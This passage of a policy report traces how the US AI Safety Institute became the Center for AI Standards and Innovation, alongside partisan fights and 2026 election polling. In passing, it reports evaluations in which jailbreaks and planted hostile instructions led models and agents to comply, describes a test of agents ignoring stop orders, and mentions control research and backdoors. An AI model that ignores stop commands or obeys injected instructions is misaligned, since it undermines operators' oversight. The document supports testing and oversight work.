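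Vance's admirers liked what the researchers disliked about his speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described it as a rejection of European-style precaution. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue".

### Safety, security and innovation

Safety, security and innovation give an institute different work, though officials often use the words interchangeably. Safety, as the early summits used it, covers unintended harm, such as accidents, systems that escape their operators' control, unfair treatment of some groups, and wider damage to society. Security covers deliberate harm: misuse by criminals, cyber attacks, weapons, and the activities of hostile states. Innovation is a reason to test rather than a kind of harm. On this view, companies sell more when buyers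 can trust a measurement, so testing becomes a service to industry.

Five questions that an institute might study, sorted by these meanings, come out like this:

| Question for a test | Group | Prospects under the new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model find and exploit a flaw in hospital software? | Security | Good |
| Does a model give a novice useful help in making a pathogen? | Security | Good |
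| Does an AI agent carry on with a task after its operator tells it to stop? | Safety (loss of control) | Uncertain |
| Does a model that ranks job applicants mark down one ethnic group? | Safety (bias) | Poor |
| How many times must testers repeat a task before they can compare two models' scores? | Innovation | Good, especially in the United States |

Three of the five do well. The test for bias does badly because bias does not involve hostile intent, and a company racing to release a model is unlikely to ask for the test. The stubborn agent is the hard case because no enemy is involved, but the result could be as bad as an attack.

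The line between safety and security is less firm than the table makes it look. The Bletchley summit treated misuse as a safety issue, so the same cyber test counted as safety in 2023 and as security in 2025. The test is also relevant to loss of control, since an agent that can break into a server for a criminal could do it without being asked. An institute's staff can therefore keep much of their work by describing it differently. The tests an institute runs are better evidence than its name of whether its tasks have survived.

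### Retreat or focus

One interpretation of the move from "safety" to "security" is that governments stopped worrying about risk because they wanted investment. Another is that they dropped an overly broad term but kept their focus on the risks that could kill the most people.

There is a fair case for the move to security. The governments at Bletchley had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as their greatest concerns. An institute with limited staff cannot study everything, and other public bodies already deal with discrimination and privacy. Ministers of any party find it hard to argue against testing whether a chatbot can help build a weapon, so this work should last longer. Britain also said it objected to the Paris text because it paid too little attention to danger.

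But that defence works only for particular institutes. The summits themselves moved from safety to access, investment and sustainability, not to security, and the New Delhi signatories gave security only a few general sentences. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an approving newsletter article, described New Delhi as a shift away from "theoretical hazards", though "retreat" is a better word than "shift".

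Even for the institutes, a focus on security leaves out loss of control. If the work is being narrowed to the gravest risks, loss of control should be among them, as it was at Bletchley and Seoul. But no hostile state is behind it, and work on it has no obvious customer. It was also the most speculative of the early concerns, so a minister could drop it in 2025 with little political damage.

### Loss of control in 2026

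That changed in the autumn of 2026, through national statements rather than at a summit. NIST's October guidance on agents that act without instructions deals with loss of control, but describes it in other terms. The term "incident response" comes from cybersecurity, where firms plan in advance how to contain a breach and whom to tell. So loss of control returned to discussion in Washington as a security issue.

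The language was more direct in Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in November that AI could outpace human control. The AI Security Institute's letter to him was also about safety, so the institute was still addressing the subject after its change of name. Burnham also called for global action, but the most recent summit text, from New Delhi, contains nothing about control for him to build on.

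## How AI safety became a partisan subject in the United States

When Vance dismissed "AI safety" in Paris, he was repeating an argument Republicans had been making at home for more than a year. Many of them had come to associate the phrase with Democrats. This partisan coding can harm an institute even if nobody objects to its tests, because politicians tend to reject anything described in their opponents' terms.

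### Cooperation in 2023

For most of 2023, members of both parties worked on AI together. Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who then led the Senate, ran his AI project with another Democrat and two Republicans. That September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a government licence. The US institute, which the government announced two months later, never had the power to license developers.

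Schumer's group held nine closed meetings with technology executives and others. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed, although they had supporters in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, also blame the secrecy, which they say kept the press and the public from learning why the bills mattered. They had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings, so they have a stake in this explanation. Congress passed no broad AI law, and the main federal policy on AI became an executive order that a Democratic president had signed without Congress.

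### Biden's order and "woke AI"

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model then on sale had needed. It also told agencies to act on discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, and listed equity among its principles. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the safety institute in London two days later, and by the next summer she was the Democratic candidate for president.

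"Safety" covered both reports on dangerous models and the administration's equity programme, so a Republican who wanted the reports but disliked the equity programme could not easily support one and oppose the other.

Trump told a rally in Iowa that December that he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In their 2024 platform, Republicans accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" and did not mention testing.

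In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, which became the best-known example of what critics called "woke AI". Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report that portrayed federal AI policy as a route to censorship. In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

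### The Republican objections and the replies

Censorship is the most serious of the Republican objections because it is hard to detect in a chatbot. When a social network deletes a post, the author notices and can complain, but users will not know if a developer has trained a model never to raise an argument. Republicans had watched Biden's officials press social networks to remove posts about Covid-19, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over this without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. A public body that tests models for misinformation or harmful bias has to decide what counts as either, and a company that wants good relations with the government has a reason to go along with those decisions.

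Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees NIST, attacked the agency's safety standards in 2024 as "woke" and part of a plan to control speech. His argument has force against tests for bias and misinformation, but little against a test of whether a model can write attack code, which involves no political viewpoint. Trump's own order also has the defect Cruz complained of, because officials have to judge which models are neutral.

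Republicans also complain, as Vance did in Paris, that large firms use safety rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He had some reason to be suspicious, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023. But Biden's threshold exempted almost all start-ups. A better version of this worry is that a testing institute depends on a few large developers for access and experienced staff. That is a reason to give the institute legal rights of access, though few Republicans drew that conclusion in 2024.

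Critics who worry about innovation argue that every requirement delays a release while Chinese competitors face no such delay, and that officials will write rules for the wrong dangers. Fifty different state laws would, in their view, make this worse, so Republican leaders tried in 2025 to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The argument is reasonable against badly written state laws, but it applies less to voluntary tests. These take some of a developer's staff time and perhaps cause a short delay, although a company might feel unable to refuse one if all its rivals have accepted.

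Cruz also complained about foreign influence. In November 2024, as the American government was hosting the first meeting of the international network of institutes, he wrote to the attorney general to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. The strongest version of the complaint is that officials could agree abroad on definitions and tests that Congress never voted on, and that American companies would then have to accept them. But the network cannot bind anyone, and American officials could use it to spread their own testing methods. Cruz's question about registration was not evidence that anyone had broken the law.

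### "Doomers", Anthropic and effective altruism

"Doomer" is an insult for someone who thinks advanced AI might kill most or all people. Sacks argued in August 2025 that events had proved the doomers wrong, because no company had raced ahead of the others and their models were becoming more alike. His point was fair at the time, but it became harder to defend in 2026, after AI agents carried out or helped with a series of hacks.

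Republican critics often connect doomers with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often count AI among the greatest dangers. Its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The movement's reputation suffered in 2023, when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud. Anthropic has many links with the movement, so the company's critics tend to treat Anthropic, effective altruism and AI safety as one thing.

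The links between safety groups and AI companies are real. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety groups, as close to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. She also reports that Trump's allies had opened a "new front" against Anthropic and the safety advocates in the movement. But many people who worry about AI don't share their employers' interests. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, dropped a planned $25 million gift to an industry campaign group partly because his staff revolted, and their revolt is hard to explain as a plot to help Anthropic.

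### Where the parties divide internally

Some Republicans want tougher rules than many Democrats do. Hawley has continued to work with Democrats. In 2026 he and Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators liable for hacking by their AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, whose bill would codify the US centre, also introduced one that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

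Populist conservatives often come to the subject through its effect on jobs, families and electricity bills. Fortune (2025) reported that Hawley and other Republicans were worried about the spread of the data centres that AI companies need. *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard and Democrats pounce*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, urged Republican leaders to drop their attempt to block state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against one version of that proposal in July 2025.

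In November 2026 a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its three chairs include Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who evidently did not think the phrase "AI safety" would seriously hurt him with voters at home.

Some Democrats have resisted regulation. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote the bill, has now won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi is leaving. Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat who had industry support in 2026, mentions concerns about AI but stresses "innovation and competitiveness". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation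 bill* reported in June 2026 that industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its main donors are Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among its donors. The totals vary because the sources count spending differently, and some of the figures in the table overlap. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, used the networks' overall spending. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted only spending for or against candidates that super PACs had reported by 6 November.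 The figures for the donors' wider giving come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

| Spender or donor | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own total | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Overall spending | NDTV Profit |
| Safety and populist super PACs | $44.4 million | Reported spending on races | Gage |
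| Industry super PACs | $27.9 million | Reported spending on races | Gage |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million | All contributions, mainly to Republicans | Miller and colleagues |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | All spending on the election | NDTV Profit |

By either count, the groups that want stricter rules spent more than the industry's groups. This weakens the view of safety advocates as outsiders and gives some support to the Republican complaint that wealthy donors are promoting the cause.

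Both networks supported candidates from both parties. By late September, Leading the Future had supported more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats. Public First's beneficiaries included Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The networks' most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary, which Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they had spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

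Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because Leading the Future, the industry's group, mostly chose safe seats. Sledge calculated just before the election that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

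The donors' personal gifts were much more partisan. Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz gave mainly to Republicans, in sums far larger than most of the AI groups' spending. Democrats could therefore run against "Big Tech" and Republicans together, even though many Democrats had taken the industry's money.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January 2027 the US centre will operate under divided government, which was associated with about half the risk of termination in Lewis's study of agencies.

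In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major". The figure is not good evidence of a mandate for AI safety, though safety advocates have treated it as one. The question put AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about a local electricity bill gave the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI.

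A survey from August 2026 suggests that worries about the effects of data centres were more common than distrust of AI. Researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and asked opponents to give their reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

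A "major factor" also need not be the deciding one. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. In the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of about 79,500 people, 44% said they cast their House vote to express opposition to him (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted Republican.

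The August researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after controlling for party and ideology. This is some evidence that views on data centres affect which candidates people support, though people may also adopt the opinions of candidates they already like.

Local votes are similarly ambiguous. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which favours light regulation, notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. In the clearest exit-poll result about AI itself, two-thirds of voters thought it would do society more harm than good.

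### Do voters divide as their leaders do?

Republican and Democratic voters mostly don't disagree about AI, at least on what they want. The polls below run from newest to oldest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is the best because it drew on a random sample. *Trump and AI* (2026) used online panels, which are less reliable. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported a poll that sorted people by their 2024 vote. Public First conducted it, and is apparently a polling firm unconnected with the campaign network of the same name.

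| Date in 2026 | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
| 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters, ±4 points | Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| 15–16 September | The same | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |
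| August | 1,000 adults | Oppose a data centre in their community | 65% | 76% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |
| July | Not stated | Oppose a data centre within 3 miles | Not stated | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | Washington Examiner |

Republicans chose safety over innovation almost as often as Democrats did. AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in each party, said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. The parties differ more over pace and data centres, and much more over Trump. So the word "safety" does not seem to repel Republican voters, even if it repels Republican officials. But voters asked to choose between safety and innovation can take "safety" to mean anything from protecting children to preventing extinction, so choosing it does not amount to support for a testing institute.

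Neither party had a consistent polling lead on AI by the autumn. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead on trust to handle AI in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. AP-NORC then found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, with the gap between the parties too small to be meaningful. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought both the administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly.

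MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported that campaigns and outside groups had spent over $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, with attacks from both parties. Republican candidates' online posts on the subject were more negative than Democrats', according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Republicans start to turn on data centers as midterm elections approach* reported that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned AI companies that data centres were hurting its candidates.

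Democrats may now claim AI regulation as their own issue. A Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, taken in the days up to the election, found that 83% wanted their next presidential candidate to refuse campaign money from AI companies. Segye Ilbo reported the poll in *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a stricter version of his bill on advanced models. If safety becomes a Democratic campaign theme, Republicans who now support it quietly will find it harder to keep doing so.

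### How the label reaches an institute

An institute's name is the easiest thing about it for a minister to change, as Lutnick did, and for an opponent to attack. Even if the staff keep doing the same work, they learn from a new name which words to avoid in grants, job advertisements and report titles.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also assigned the US centre work on the national security risks of advanced models. The centre thus lost the subjects that Republicans associated with Democrats. Loss of control was at a disadvantage for a different reason, because the people best known for worrying about it were called "doomers".

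Few people can test an advanced AI model, and many of them have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, or at research groups that effective altruist donors support. These ties expose institute staff to political suspicion, which has not come only from Republicans. In 2024, some NIST employees reportedly objected to the institute's plan to hire Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, because of such ties. In 2026, the administration removed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, from the US centre. Political donations add to the risk because American law makes larger ones public by name. Several AI researchers gave money to pro-safety groups in 2026, and anyone vetting applicants could look them up.

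A Republican-controlled Congress funded the centre for fiscal 2026, so the label did not stop the money altogether. Appropriations normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes, and Trump's signature, to fund the centre.

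## The United States from 2023 to 2025: a safety institute becomes a standards centre

When Republicans took over the executive branch in January 2025, they inherited an institute with a broad founding mandate, about a year of work behind it and a growing role in national security. Over the next six months, the institute lost several parts of its mandate but kept its national security role, which then expanded.

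### A broad mandate and a small budget

The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three technical jobs. It would help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, set standards for identifying AI-generated content, and run test environments where researchers could study new risks and "address known impacts". It would also work with civil society groups and with allied institutes such as the British one. The department presented this work as support for its duties under Biden's executive order. This tied the institute politically to a document that the next president could revoke.

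Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, chose the institute's first leaders in February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became director, and Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, became chief technology officer. That May Raimondo published a strategy for the institute, which the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises. Its three broad goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support the institutions around it. By then the institute had also opened a base in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it hoped to recruit.

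Congress provided the institute with "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2024. Two Democratic and two Republican senators who had lobbied for the money earlier in the year welcomed it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. But Congress also cut NIST's total budget by nearly 12% that year, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for one-off improvements to federal agencies' technology. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, told FedScoop that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had asked for an additional $10 million in the regular budget but had not got it. So about half of the institute's identifiable money in its first year came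 from a grant that would not recur.

### Testing agreements and the turn to national security

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding, so either company could have withdrawn after the election.

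The American and British institutes published two joint reports before the end of the year, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. The American staff gave each model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them and o1 solved 45%, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. The American staff also tested Claude, then a current product, with publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and most of them worked.

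Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. The law firm Covington (2024) explained that it told the institute to run voluntary, unclassified tests of advanced models before release. AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, wrote that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks. According to the White House fact sheet (reproduced by the American Presidency Project), the memorandum also named the institute as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it closer links with the military and intelligence agencies.

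A month later the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Defense's members included the National Security Agency, and Energy's included ten national laboratories. The members would build tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers.

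Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the election, and the institute announced the task force two weeks after it. Officials may well have meant both as preparation for a Republican president, but Biden's order of October 2023 had already asked for a memorandum within 270 days, and this one was about three months late. Whatever the motive, the institute now had partners in agencies that Republicans were unlikely to call progressive.

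The institute also had some Republican support. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) quoted Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, as saying that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across the government. Groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others asked Congress to make the institute permanent, but Congress did not. Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at George Mason University, thought a Republican administration might allow "focused work on major AI risks" that a Democratic one could not.

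### The first three months under Trump

A month after Trump repealed the Biden order on 20 January 2025, Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the repeal had not abolished the institute, but he thought it was "effectively done for anyway". He had reason to think so, since Kelly had left on 5 February after a year in the job. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her exit left the institute's direction uncertain. The Commerce Department does not appear to have named a permanent successor before the end of the year.

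Two days after Kelly left, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had cancelled the institute's trips to the Paris summit. Vance travelled with two officials from the White House science office. The administration also cancelled the trips of other Commerce officials and Homeland Security staff, so it had not singled out the institute, but the cancellation was still a snub to a body that had hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco the previous November.

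The institute was still making agreements that month, including a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. The partnership outlasted two changes of name and eventually produced a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The most serious threat came from the administration's mass dismissal of probationary employees, who have usually been in their posts for a year or two at most and have weaker legal protection than other civil servants. The institute was at special risk because it was new and had few longer-serving staff. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary staff expected to lose their jobs, which would leave the institute "gutted".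 Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500, but some of its sources said nobody had made a final decision. Lawfare gave the number as 497.

In an interview with Axios (2025), Jim Secreto, who had worked for Raimondo, made the best argument for keeping the institute's staff. He said that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would need technical and nonpartisan people to carry it out.

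On 3 March the department dismissed 73 NIST employees, about 15% of the number Lawfare had given. According to Axios (2025), 42 of these worked in the offices that handle subsidies for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS and Science Act, and none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) also counted 73, but described the 42 as people hired under the act's special provisions. Neither gave a separate figure for the institute.

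It is unclear why the number fell so far. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to dismiss such staff, which may have made Commerce more cautious. However, one dismissed employee told GovExec, in a remark that Nextgov carried, that NIST seemed to think the ruling did not apply to it. The mass dismissal that the February reports predicted did not happen, but the reports may still have done damage, because people who can test advanced AI models can easily find better-paid work.

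### New wording for outside partners

The institute also ran a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, with about 280 members by the U.S. Department of Commerce's count. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the members a revised research agreement. The earlier agreement had included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected members to contribute. NIST had removed all three terms, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and had asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

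These changes applied to outside partners and did not directly affect how the institute's own staff tested models. They showed which subjects the new leadership wanted to drop, though the consortium had already begun to move away from one of them, bias. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press said members had argued that bias and discrimination ran through all of the consortium's work, but its "Society and Technology" working group was turned into one on safety and security. On this account, people focused on bias had been losing to those focused on safety before both lost to those focused on innovation.

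### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is odd, because the institute's guidance was voluntary and developers could decline its agreements. When NIST (2025) summarised the change for its advisory committee that month, it left out the charge of censorship and stressed that the centre would stay inside NIST.

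The tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement are a better guide than the rhetoric. The table compares them with what the institute had been told to do, or was already doing, before Trump took office.

| Task | Institute, to January 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
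| Contact with industry | Main point of contact | Main point of contact | Kept |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Unclassified tests on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Unclassified tests on the same three | Kept |
| Work with security agencies | TRAINS task force | Coordination with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Standards and guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
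| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None | Dropped |
| Effects on society | Addressing "known impacts" | None | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No specific task | Compare them with American models, track their adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Align methods with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American "dominance" of standards | Purpose reversed |

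The top four tasks in the table come almost directly from Biden's last year in office, and two appear in his memorandum in nearly the same words. The row on foreign models mentions backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let an outsider control or spy on a system. The table does not show how much time staff gave to each task.

CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a new phrase that sounds like an instruction to ignore dangers nobody has yet observed, such as loss of control. It could also be read more generously as permitting work on any risk that staff can design a test for, since testing is how risks become demonstrable.

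Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new centre a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) of Harvard's Kennedy School saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie is more accurate about testing, and Carvao about the work's purposes and everything outside national security. MacKenzie's group had campaigned to save the institute's staff, so it had a reason to encourage the administration by calling the result continuity.

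### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended steps for federal agencies. It repeated the June tasks on dangerous abilities and foreign models and gave CAISI several more:

- Study whether advanced Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line or censor their answers, and publish the results where appropriate.
- Help write guidance for federal agencies on evaluating the AI systems they use, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
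- Work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a programme to make models easier to interpret, control and defend against attack.
- Help to bring AI into the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents.
- Recruit leading AI researchers, as several other agencies were also told to do.

The DARPA programme is surprising because it includes research on control, which studies how to keep an AI system within limits even if it tries to get round them. This is a large part of what people at Bletchley had meant by "issues of control". The plan justified the research by the needs of defence, where commanders cannot use a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Loss of control was therefore still among the centre's tasks in 2025, although nobody in the administration presented it as a matter of safety.

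The plan did not come with money, and IFP's later estimate of what its tasks would cost was several times the centre's budget.

### What the centre published

CAISI published its first large evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When staff used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Staff also planted hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the leading American models.

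The methods look much like those of 2024, and the security findings are useful to any company thinking of building on DeepSeek's models. But the centre also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, and ran no matching test for an American political slant. Results from such a one-sided test can still be accurate. Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Before the end of the year, the centre also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

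CAISI continued to test American models, but the companies chose which results to reveal and announced flaws after fixing them. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic also described CAISI's attempts to break its safeguards. This testing was arguably more useful than the 2024 reports because it led to fixes, while the reports only measured risks.

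The centre made slower progress on its written guidance. In July 2024 the institute issued a draft on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models, and it revised the draft in January 2025, days before Trump took office. The guidance still seems to have been a draft at the end of 2025.

### Durability at the end of 2025

The centre still existed, in the same agency, with its main agreements intact and most of its testing work retained. It had lost subjects on which it had never done much, since both of its 2024 model reports were about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Its tasks therefore changed less than a comparison of the founding announcement with Lutnick's statement would suggest. The consortium probably lost more. When NIST relaunched it in 2026, the agency spoke of "restarting" a group on chemical and biological security, so even some work that fitted the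 new priorities had lapsed.

Resources are harder to judge. The sums below are ceilings or totals that cover more than the centre.

| Fiscal year | What the president requested | What was provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate figure for the institute, which did not exist when Biden sent his budget | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus the one-off $10 million grant |
| 2025 | $65 million for all of Commerce's AI work, including the institute (Biden) | A stopgap law for the whole year, which kept most programmes near their 2024 level |
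| 2026 | A cut of about $325 million to NIST as a whole (Trump) | Up to $10 million from Congress |

The steady $10 million was a better result than a small unit could expect from a president who wanted to shrink its parent agency. It was still a loss, because the one-off grant had gone, prices had risen, and the centre had more tasks and more models to test. Without a published head count, it is impossible to say how many staff the centre had lost by the end of 2025, but it had lost its director, and the Paris episode and the threat of dismissal gave others good reasons to leave.

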